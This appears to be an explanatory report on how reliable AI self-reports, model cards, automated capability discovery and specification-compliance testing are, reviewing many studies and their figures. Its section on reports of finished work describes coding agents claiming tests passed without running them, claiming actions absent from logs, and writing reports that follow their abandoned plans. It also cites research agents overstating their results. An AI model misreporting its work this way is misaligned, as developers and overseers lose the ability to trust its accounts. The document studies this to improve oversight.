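"I would tell you if you were wrong" is a claim about what a model tends to do, and a model could be wrong about this even if it is right about its abilities. Researchers often give models personality questionnaires designed for people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers on two kinds of questionnaire with their behavior. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all now more than a year old.

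One questionnaire measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other, based on psychology's theory of planned behavior, asked about a specific intention, such as whether the model meant to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The models then did four tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty about confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with others against the evidence) and implicit bias.

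The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing, with only three of 88 correlations significant and two of those in the wrong direction. Specific intentions were better predictors when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, similar to what psychologists find in people. On the implicit bias task it was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with *more* stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can also show more of it, but a user would still have drawn the wrong conclusion from the model's answer.

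Correlations varied widely between models, from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measure whether a model's behavior changed along with its answers when the researchers varied settings such as the system prompt, not whether its typical answer was accurate. A model could greatly overstate its honesty in every setting and still have a high correlation if it claimed a little more honesty in the settings where it was more honest.

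Within one conversation, a model's description of itself can also lead it to act consistently with that description. Users are more likely to ask about a tendency in one conversation and depend on it in another. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the behavioral tests in separate conversations, self-reports were still linked to behavior for implicit bias and honesty, but the link largely disappeared for sycophancy, which depended heavily on the immediate context. Giving the model a persona made its questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make its behavior match them. Consistent answers may therefore only describe a character, and someone who wants to know whether a model is sycophantic should test its behavior.

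### Reports on finished work

An agent's report on work it has just done should be the most reliable kind of self-report, because the model can see the record of that work. Readers can check the report too, because the software running the agent logs every command. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with these logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and they covered 15 model versions.

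On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, mostly because the messages were short. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover only 4/59, or about 7%, of the actions. A report that correctly said "I updated all 12 files" would count as covering only one of those updates. A sparse report was also a weak warning sign, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

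False or unsupported claims are a bigger problem. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The tests may well have passed if run, but the agent had no evidence of this, and the developer could not tell that from the message. Another agent claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contains no such command.

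Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, but they had deliberately sampled from every category of verdict, so the proportion does not apply to reports in general. A language model that judged the same claims accepted 66 and agreed with the human coding on only 56% of them, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts on the claims they had not checked by hand.

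The reports were also less faithful when the work had not gone as planned. Agents dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had announced. An agent's final message tended to match the log if it had followed its plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). A developer who remembers the plan may find such a report especially convincing.

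The problem extends beyond everyday programming. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that agents working on AI research overstated their results in their write-ups. For the newest models, the figures come from the developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, mentioned earlier, appear to show fewer false self-reports than before, but they don't replace checking the work itself.

Some of that checking is easy to automate. When an agent reports that tests passed, a program can search the log for a test run after the last code change and show its result beside the claim. If there was no such run, the developer can see that without deciding how far to trust the agent.

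## How automated testing can write a capability report

A model usually describes its own abilities without testing them. Software can produce a better-supported description by summarizing what the developer has published or by giving the model thousands of tasks and reporting the results.

### Cards from existing documents

Many models on public sharing sites have little or no documentation, and several research groups have tried to generate it automatically. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, describes an early one from 2024, CardGen, which drew on a model's repository and papers. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents a newer program, MCGenie, which gives a language model the paper about a system, its configuration files and other technical files. The language model fills in a template made up of the sections that Mitchell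 and colleagues proposed in 2018, plus two on how to use the system and what hardware it needs.

Toma and colleagues tested MCGenie on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were fully correct when checked against the source files, and the typical card with errors had one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or claims that did not match the cited document. The generated cards differed most from human-written ones in sections that require judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. Papers were by far the most useful input, while configuration files made little difference. All 48 models already had cards of at least 1,000 words, so the method may do worse on poorly documented models, where it is most needed.

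"Correct" here means faithful to the source. If a paper reports 80% on a coding test, a generated card that repeats that figure counts as correct, even if nobody can get more than 62% under the same conditions. The card also lacks any result the developer left out and any ability nobody tested. Programs like MCGenie can make scattered information easier to find and compare, but their cards contain no new evidence about behavior.

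### Automated Capability Discovery, step by step

To get new evidence, a program has to run the model. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the test writer, invent tasks for a subject model, the model under test. The same model can play both parts. The process has seven steps:

1. The program keeps an archive of task families, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round it shows the test writer a family that the subject solved, and summaries of some others.
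2. The test writer proposes a new family, with two tasks, instructions and Python code for scoring. It can revise the proposal several times after seeing how the subject does, to fix mistakes and adjust the difficulty.
3. A novelty filter compares the proposal with the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decides whether the new one is "interestingly new", and the program discards it if not.
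4. The subject attempts the tasks, reasoning in writing before it answers. The program repeats the test five times.
5. Code scores the tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o acts as an automated judge for the rest. The subject needs a 60% success rate to pass.
6. After the last round, software groups families with similar descriptions into clusters, and GPT-4o names them.
7. The test writer picks surprising successes and failures from each cluster, explains them, and writes an overall summary.

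The 60% threshold is low for a claim that a model *can* do something. If it means at least three successes in five attempts, a model that solves a task only 40% of the time will pass about 32% of the time.

### Results on GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both test writer and subject. The novelty filter kept 1,330 task families, which formed 25 clusters. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each family kept. The paper's figure of about $0.10 per task is the cost per round. Even $0.34 is cheap, since a person earned $0.25 for checking a single task in the study.

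GPT-4o passed about 89% of the families, but its success rate varied widely between clusters.

| Cluster | Families | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and emotional intelligence | 61 | 100% |
| Legal interpretation and contract drafting | 41 | 100% |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95.0% |
| Strategic planning and ethical decisions | 48 | 91.7% |
| Solving and creating puzzles | 104 | 70.2% |
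| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |

GPT-4o may really have been better at drafting contracts than at mathematics. But a wrong number is easier to catch than a badly drafted clause, so a lenient judge could produce the same pattern.

To validate the results, Lu and colleagues recruited people who had used chatbots and gave them up to two minutes per task. They judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. That is a good result, since human-made tests also have defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects, all confirmed by the original authors, in a benchmark that had been through several rounds of expert review. Newer task generators may do better. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), four researchers gave 100 automatically generated tasks for AI agents an average rating above 2.98 out of 3.

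Agreement between the judge and the human raters is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86, where

F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

*TP* is the number of answers that both the judge and the people passed, *FP* the number that only the judge passed, and *FN* the number that only the people passed. If people accept a share *s* of the answers, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 2*s*/(1 + *s*). That equals 0.86 when *s* is about 75%, so a judge that never rejects anything could get this score. The paper also describes its F1 scores as class-balanced. If that means averaging the scores for passes and failures, 0.86 is much stronger evidence that the judge agrees with people.

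The judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. A judge in *LongDS-Bench* (2026) erred the same way, passing 22 wrong answers and failing 9 right ones. More worryingly, the judge's pass rate for GPT-4o stayed roughly level as tasks got harder, while the pass rate from human graders fell steeply. Human error may explain some of this gap, since two minutes is too little time to check a difficult proof. Either way, the judge's verdicts are least trustworthy on the hard tasks, which reveal the most about what a model can do.

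The written report introduces new errors. Its abstract calls the subject "the GPT-4 model", which is older than GPT-4o. Its overview lists strategic planning among the weaknesses, although GPT-4o passed 91.7% of the families in that cluster, slightly above its overall average.

### A wrong answer among the successes

Lu and colleagues present one result as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task describes three views of a solid object and asks what it is:

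- From the front, it has a square base, 4 units on each side, with a triangular top 3 units high.
- From the side, it is a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall including the triangle.
- From above, it is a square, 4 units on each side.

GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total. A pyramid's height is the distance from base to apex, so it cannot be both 3 and 5. A square pyramid also looks like a plain triangle from the front and the side, with no square or rectangle underneath. The shapes fit a block with a pyramid on top much better.

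The task is also flawed. The front view shows a square 4 units high under a triangle 3 units high, so the object should be 7 units tall, but it is only 5 units tall in the side view, so no solid fits both. A block 2 units high with a 3-unit pyramid on top would match the side view, but its lower part would not look square from the front. The best answer would have pointed out the contradiction.

The test writer, the judge and the researchers who chose the example all missed this error. Once the judge had passed the answer, the archive recorded a success, and later rounds could treat the task as one GPT-4o had mastered and build on it. The report's emphasis on surprising successes makes the problem worse, because a surprising success is more likely than an ordinary one to be a grading error. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a hard kind of task, and the judge wrongly passes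 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge will pass about 48 of the 50 right answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 80% of the recorded successes will be false.

This is only one example, but it isn't the only doubtful one in the paper's selection. In another "success", written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test writer, GPT-4o modeled an ecosystem in caves lit by glowing crystals. Its equation for the quantity of crystals was

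d*x*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*x*₁ − *d*₁*x*₁.

GPT-4o listed several equilibria with crystals present, but these exist only if *r*₁ equals *d*₁. In that case, the stability test it proposed always fails, because one of the quantities that should be negative is zero. In two more successes, the task is about one invented language or species but the answer is about another. Each family contains two tasks, so the researchers may have printed the wrong answer beside the instructions.

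Some of the failures are clear. GPT-4o started with 5, added 3, multiplied by 2, subtracted 4, and got 10 instead of 12. Another failure is debatable. GPT-4o was told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. Most people would expect "Cat", but the word was already capitalized by the third step, so a case-sensitive search for "dog" would also have left it unchanged.

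Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand because they found no good automatic way to identify surprising results. Human raters marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, and the model's predictions of what would surprise people were unreliable.

### Mapping a subject before testing it

Automated Capability Discovery relies on the test writer to think of new things to test. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, divide a domain into areas and each area into capabilities, then write tasks for each capability. They had OpenAI's o4-mini do this for mathematics, and it produced ten areas, 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks.

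Testing every capability of every model would be expensive, so the method uses results from some capabilities to predict others. Software converts each description into a point on a map, with similar capabilities close together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the subject's score at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. In the simplest case, with a starting variance of 1 and one exact measurement, the remaining variance at distance *d* from that measurement is

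1 − exp(−*d*²/*l*²),

where *l* determines how far a result carries over to its neighbors. At half of *l* the variance is 0.22, so testing there would add little. At twice *l* it is 0.98, so the first result says almost nothing about that capability.

The program can next test the most uncertain capability, or the one that should most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules on o3-mini's scores. The second rule reduced uncertainty faster, but the two improved prediction accuracy at similar rates.

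The method works only if similar capabilities have similar scores, and some of the results cast doubt on this. Within algebra, o1-mini scored 57% on nonlinear systems but 1% on symmetric polynomials. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 48% on symmetric polynomials, so o1-mini may have been able to solve the problems but failed to give its answers in the required format. All five models in the detailed results scored 17% or less on Stirling numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups, and 100% on four kinds of logic and proof task. These scores could reflect real gaps and abilities, or they could come from a faulty answer key or an overly generous scoring rule. A person should read some of the answers before a card lists Stirling numbers as a weakness.

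The answer keys did well in a manual check of 180 tasks. The solution from o4-mini was right for 172 of them. When o4-mini reviewed the solutions, it rejected 7 of the 8 wrong ones and 14 right ones, so only one of the 159 tasks it kept had a wrong answer. Eight wrong solutions are too few to measure how reliably the review catches them, though, and the 12 capabilities in the check did not include Stirling numbers. The check also found that many tasks within a capability were alike, so the 8,529 tasks provide less information than that many independent ones would.

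### Successors on frontier models

Researchers have since built on both methods. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extends the prompts from Automated Capability Discovery. The most useful results on current models come from *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write tests in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

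Each task includes data files that the subject has to analyze. The test writer builds the task, attempts it three times, and uses a judge's comments to remove shortcuts and ambiguities. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the hardest version. In one task, the subject had to count molecules by their genetic barcodes. Counting the distinct barcodes solved the first version. The test writer then added realistic sequencing errors, which made copies of one barcode look like different barcodes, and all three attempts failed.

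| Subject model | Average on tests by Claude Opus 4.8 | Average on tests by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5 on tests that Sol had written, probably because the process favors tasks that the test writer fails, which lowers the writer's own score. Similarly, Opus 4.8 scored 50.7% on its own biology tests, compared with 90.4% on the human-made benchmark they started from. A model card could accurately report either number, but the 50.7% comes from tasks selected because Opus 4.8 found them hard.

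Kim and colleagues report that average scores on tests generated by Opus 4.8 were 22.4 points lower in biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science than on human-made benchmarks. On tests generated by Sol, they were only 5.7 and 18.1 points lower. Some of the added difficulty may come from ambiguity. Opus 4.8 and Sol also rated the quality of all the tests, with no human raters, and gave the generated ones higher marks overall. But in materials science they rated the human-made tasks 4.76 out of 5 for having a clear, checkable answer, and the generated ones 3.49 and 3.93.

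In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents could write a short test that ranked models in the same order as an expensive one. Five agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each had 16 hours to imitate SWE-bench Verified and another 16 for Terminal-Bench 2.1. They could see the official scores of seven models but not of three others. Among all pairs of models with different official scores, Zhu and colleagues then counted how often the new test ranked the same model higher.

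The best test, written by Opus 4.7, got 69% of the pairs right. Guessing would get 50%, and five of the ten tests did worse. One test got 70% of the pairs right when its author had seen both models' scores, but only 14% when the pair included an unseen model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such tests are "far from being reliable substitutes" for the expensive ones. The agents had a hard job because about 50 short tasks had to stand in for long sessions of software work, and newer models might do better. For now, a ranking from an automatically written test deserves little weight unless a separate test supports it.

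### How much a search covers

After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. If a fifth kept passing, another 5,000 rounds would add about 1,000 families, so the search was clearly unfinished. The other four fifths were too similar to earlier proposals, but that does not show that the search had covered four fifths of GPT-4o's abilities. An ability that the test writer never proposes testing does not affect the pass rate, even if customers use it every day.

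The rate also depends on how strict the filter is. A strict filter would soon reject nearly everything, making the search look complete, while a lenient one could keep accepting small variations indefinitely.

Changing the test writer shows how much a single search can miss. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, the same filter kept 2,873 families in 46 clusters, more than twice as many as before. Many were about subjects such as quantum-inspired music and alien languages, and there was no cluster for legal drafting or recipes. GPT-4o's pass rate was about 90%, almost the same as in the first run. Two cards based on these runs would therefore report similar overall scores for almost entirely different subjects. Lu and colleagues found that three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the test writer covered similar topics, but this only shows that the test writer chooses topics consistently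 and doesn't establish that its coverage is good.

Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single response of at most 1,000 tokens, so more rounds of testing would not have shown whether the subject model could read a chart, use a browser or work on a program for a day.

A limited budget also forces a choice between finding more kinds of failure and confirming the ones already found. *ProbeLLM* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a score for a search:

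*U* = Σ min(*n*ₖ, *m*),

where *n*ₖ is the number of failures of kind *k*, and *m* is the most that any one kind can contribute. With *m* = 5, a hundred failures of one kind earn 5 points, while five failures each of twenty kinds earn 100. This suits a card well, because readers need to know about recurring problems more than about individual mistakes. The score still depends on how software groups the failures, and it gives no credit for showing that the model does something reliably.

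### When the test writer is weaker than its subject

Automated testing is easiest when the model writing the tests is stronger than the model being tested, but the developer of the best available model has no stronger one to use. When GPT-4o wrote tasks for the much smaller Llama3-8B, it found mistakes that anyone could confirm. For example, Llama3-8B calculated a monthly car loan payment of $382.00, but the formula in the task gives $377.42.

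A weaker test writer can still set tasks that it could not solve itself if the way it builds them determines the answer. In the barcode task, it added the sequencing errors to the data, so it had the correct count of molecules. This method doesn't work for many important abilities. Testing whether a model can find a new proof or spot a subtle flaw in an experiment requires somebody who can recognize a good answer. If the test writer's answer key is wrong for 5% of tasks, even a perfect subject will score only about 95%, and the card will list the test writer's mistakes as the subject's weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's score of 94.0% on Sol's tests is close to that level, so some of its failures may be due to errors in the tests.

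A weaker model also tends to test for the wrong weaknesses. Sol refined its tests against its own failures, so Astra's score shows that Astra has overcome many of Sol's difficulties. The score gives little information about which new kinds of work Astra can do or where it fails in ways that Sol would not anticipate.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several test writers to widen coverage, and Afkanpour and colleagues suggest combining several models' verdicts using statistical methods that estimate how reliable each model is. Using several models would reduce errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they all share, such as missing the contradiction in a badly described solid.

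Lu and colleagues rightly advise using their method to "augment, not replace" existing tests of safety, alignment and capabilities, and having people review the examples. A person can often confirm a surprising failure in minutes and then test for it again on fresh tasks. A surprising success needs more careful checking, because it may only reflect a lenient judge. If the search finds no failures in some area, the card should state which model wrote the tests and how many it ran there, and should not treat this as evidence that the subject has no weaknesses.

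## Whether automated testing can check existing documents

An automatically written card covers whatever the test writer thought to try. Checking an existing document starts from a published claim, and every test targets that claim. The tester doesn't have to decide what to cover, but the check will never reveal an ability or a weakness that the document leaves out.

### Testing what a developer has promised

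The most developed example checks specifications, documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, use three steps:

1. They split the specification into separate statements, such as one asking the model to be rationally optimistic.
2. GPT-4.1 turns each statement into scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and each scenario into prompts. Ratings from a judge model guide its next proposals. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw both good and bad responses.
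3. The subject model responds, and a judge model marks each response as following the statement or not.

The study tested 16 models from six developers on 118 statements from three documents. Its main measure, three-way consistency, uses a specification, subject model and judge from the same developer, because a developer's model should at least satisfy that developer's rules when judged by that developer's own model. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The "gaps of up to 20%" in the paper's abstract are differences between developers. Each developer fell 18 to 36 points short of full consistency.

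SpecEval tests whether models behave as their developers promised, not what they are able to do. A low three-way score is bad for the developer whether the model broke the rule, the judge misread it or the rule was unclear. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that misunderstands a rule may misunderstand it in the same way when it acts as judge. The scores also don't estimate how often models break rules in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts partly to provoke violations. Google's score is the most doubtful because its "specification" was a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. All 16 models tested are now at least a year and a half old.

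One statement in OpenAI's specification asked the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges followed the wording and missed its purpose, failing several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Averaging judges from three companies did not remove the error, and Ahmed and colleagues found it only by reading the judges' explanations. They blame the statement's wording, so the check had found a fault in the document, although the scores suggested a fault in the models.

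Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran a similar check on newer specifications from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. Two Claude models violated Anthropic rules worded as hard constraints on 0 of 88 and 3 of 87 prompts, while GPT-4o violated OpenAI rules of the same kind on 58 of 160 (36%). If a single violation across the four prompts counts as breaking a rule, GPT-4o broke 71% of those rules. Anyone running such a check should choose which way to count before seeing any results.

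GPT-4o is 16 months older than the specification it was tested against, which explains some of its failures. On a shorter version of the test, it had a violation rate of 41.5%, compared with 31.7% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. The two Claude models still did better on OpenAI's rules, with violation rates of 22% and 23%.

Some of the measured violations may come from the checking software, which tended to drop qualifiers when it turned passages into rules. A rule with an exception became absolute, so the software could record a violation when a model correctly used the exception. Rhodes and Singer conclude that this inflates violation rates.

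### A worked check of one sentence

The same steps can test a sentence about an ability or a limitation. A single clear violation contradicts a promise never to do something, but most capability claims are about rates, so the tester also needs a sample size and a pass mark.

Some sentences can't be tested. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic warns that the model's output quality varies by language, which a difference between any two languages would confirm. An automated filter could set such sentences aside, but it might also discard useful ones. Rhodes and Singer's filter used three models to select rules that a single response could follow or break. In a small sample from the developers' specifications, a human expert would have kept 94% of the rules the filter kept, but also 56% of those it rejected.

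A better claim to test from the same card concerns closed-book factual questions, which a model answers without looking anything up. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, "giving both more correct and more incorrect answers". This describes both an ability and a limitation. Every response is correct, incorrect or an abstention, so if the shares of correct and incorrect answers both rise, the share of abstentions must fall. The tester therefore only needs to compare the two models' shares of correct and incorrect answers. The design below is an illustration.

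| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the same questions, the newer model gives a larger share of correct answers and a larger share of incorrect ones |
| Models | Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which have the same weights as the two Mythos models, at the same effort setting, without search or fallback |
| Tasks | 1,500 newly written questions with one short answer each, about facts from before 2025, outside biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
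| Scoring | A program compares responses with the answer key; a person who cannot see which model responded settles unclear cases |
| Smallest difference that matters | 1 percentage point |
| Supported if | The 95% intervals for both differences lie entirely above zero |
| Contradicted if | The 95% interval for either difference lies entirely below 1 point |
| Inconclusive if | Anything else happens |

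The choice of subjects keeps the safeguards from interfering, and the early cutoff gives neither model an advantage from more recent training data. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. For incorrect answers, let *b* be the number of questions that only the newer model gets wrong, and *c* the number that only the older one gets wrong. With *n* questions,

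difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*.

If the models differ in this way on 12% of the questions, 1,500 questions give a standard error of about 0.9 points. A true difference of 3 points would then give a confidence interval entirely above zero about 92% of the time. With 150 questions, the test would usually miss a difference that size.

Suppose only the newer model is wrong on 70 questions and only the older one is wrong on 110. The difference is −2.7 points, with an interval from −4.4 to −0.9. This would contradict the sentence, because the newer model would be giving fewer incorrect answers.

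It would not show that Anthropic misreported its own test, which used other questions. The tester should next try to get Anthropic's questions and run them. If the result matched the published one, the sentence would be too broad rather than false, and Anthropic could correct it by naming the test.

Other limitations can't be checked against an answer key. Mowshowitz quotes one from Anthropic's November card, which says that Mythos 5.2 overestimates how novel a minor variation on existing work is. A tester could ask specialists to write proposals that slightly alter published research, mix them with more original ones, and compare the model's novelty ratings with those of other specialists. If the model rated the altered proposals no higher than those raters did, the result would contradict the card for that field. Specialists are expensive, so testers will be tempted to replace them with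 a judge model.

### A consistent judge that was often wrong

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge model with other ways of scoring on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline or retail customers under a written policy and can change records in a database. The benchmark's own method, called native scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw the conversation and the agent's tool calls but not the key.

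Im ran 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer request. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

The 98.2% measures consistency, which can be high even for a useless judge. A judge that passed every episode would always agree with itself, and would agree with native scoring on the 53.4% of episodes that native scoring passed. GPT-4.1-mini did little better, passing about 95.6% of all episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. If a company claimed that this agent handled at least 90% of requests correctly, the judge's scores would support the claim, but the native scores would contradict it.

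Im and a colleague labeled 120 episodes, without seeing any automated verdict or the answer key, to find out which method was more accurate. The results below are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. Native scoring matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have matched 56.8%.

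Native scoring also made errors, more often failing good episodes than passing bad ones. But the two people who labeled the episodes initially agreed on only 84.2% of them, so there was little room to do better. Both work for the same organization, so their labels are less independent than an outsider's would be.

The judge's mistakes nearly all went one way. It passed episodes that the people had failed in 39.9% of cases and did the reverse in 1.8%. A tester who knows both rates can correct for this error:

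95.6% − 39.9% + 1.8% = 57.5%.

The correction applies only to similar agents and tasks, so a tester would need new human labels for a different kind of work.

In 11 of the labeled episodes, the agent made a change that the policy did not allow, such as canceling a reservation it should have kept. Im tested whether stronger judges, or judges with the policy document, would detect these changes. All the judges in this table received the full conversation, whereas in the main experiment Im shortened long ones.

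| Method | Matched human labels on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The stronger judge was less accurate when given the policy, catching every forbidden change but also marking most of the good episodes as failures. The simple rule uses no model. It checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred, so it needs one fact per task from the answer key. It can't detect when the agent changed the wrong record, but it did as well as the best judge.

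Eleven cases is a small sample, and newer judges may do better. Still, a tester checking a document should use ordinary software for every check it can handle, and should compare a judge's verdicts with human labels before relying on it for the rest. The judge in Automated Capability Discovery was lenient, which is another reason to follow this advice.

Im's results are more discouraging for checks of whether a system behaves as promised. None of the methods in the main experiment judged the agent's compliance with the policy better than a rule that always answered "compliant". The two people who judged the episodes agreed on only 74% of them, even after discussing the criterion and judging again. Checking a system against its specification requires much the same kind of judgment, so the results depend heavily on how clearly the developer has written the rules.

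### Judges from the subject's own family

Anthropic tested whether its models favor Claude models when acting as judges. It had them rate transcripts and told them that Claude had written some of them. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, this information raised ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism.

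Rhodes and Singer checked for favoritism by having models from Google and OpenAI rescore many of the responses that their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored. Changing the judge raised or lowered the two Claude models' scores by at most 4.5 points relative to the other models. OpenAI's judge was the harshest on OpenAI's own GPT-4o, giving it a 42.5% violation rate on OpenAI's hard constraints, compared with 35.0% from Anthropic's judge and 22.5% from Google's.

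The choice of judge affected absolute scores much more than rankings. One model's overall score varied by almost 22 points between judges, but the order of the models barely changed. A claim that a new model follows the rules better than its predecessor is therefore more likely to hold under a different judge than a claim that it follows them 95% of the time. Using a different judge does not correct mistakes that all the judges share, as in the CPR case.

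### What developers already automate

OpenAI already tests its models against its specification clause by clause. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each with a short rubric for what counts as compliance. To validate the rubrics, people labeled sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers investigated any case where applying the rubric led to a different verdict. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passes if the median score is at least 6.

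GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the highest compliance rate at 89%, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts. With 596 prompts, a 2-point gap could easily be chance, but having another company's model grade the same responses would be an easy way to check whether the grader favored its own. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones. With fewer than three per clause on average, the results are weak evidence of whether a model follows any particular clause.

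Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is much larger, but it doesn't start from the sentences of a document. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on about 30 kinds of behavior. Anthropic concluded from such results in June that misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 was "low" and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The audit supplies evidence for the card's claims, but someone else would have to check them.

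Anthropic has released a smaller open-source tool, Petri, that outsiders can use for this. *Petri* describes a version with 362 starting scenarios that works with any company's models. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with the tool, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript, and the reported results were averages of the three models' scores.

Petri could support or undermine a claim that one model misbehaves less than another. It can't reproduce a score from Anthropic's internal audit, which uses different scenarios. No tool could disprove a claim that uses the word "low" until that word is defined.

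### Reporting on every statement

Readers often can't tell which promises a developer has tested. Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex. The card covers avoiding actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model asks for approval when it should, though the Model Spec calls for both.

Chan proposes that system cards list every behavior in the specification and, for each one, either report an evaluation or explain why there is none. Where the specification divides a behavior into parts, as OpenAI divides honesty into not lying and expressing uncertainty, the card would do this for each part. Developers would also publish results gathered after release and accounts of serious violations.

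This would be useful even if many entries read "not tested", because readers could see which claims lack test evidence. The same format would suit sentences about capabilities and limitations. Each could link to the result that supports it, as Anthropic's remark about closed-book questions could link to its test.

Chan also sees ways the proposal could go wrong. Developers might make their promises vaguer or drop the difficult ones to improve their results. Readers might not know whether the difference between 95% and 98% adherence matters, and two companies' figures for the same behavior may not be comparable. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm the reported results.

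### Who needs what access

A reviewer can find unclear or unsupported claims without access to a model, as Simula did by comparing system cards. Testing a claim requires some access, and how much depends on what the claim is about.

| Subject of the claim | What an independent checker needs |
|---|---|
| The released product | Ordinary paid access, the exact version and settings, and a notice whenever another model responds |
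| An improvement over an older model | Access to the older model as well |
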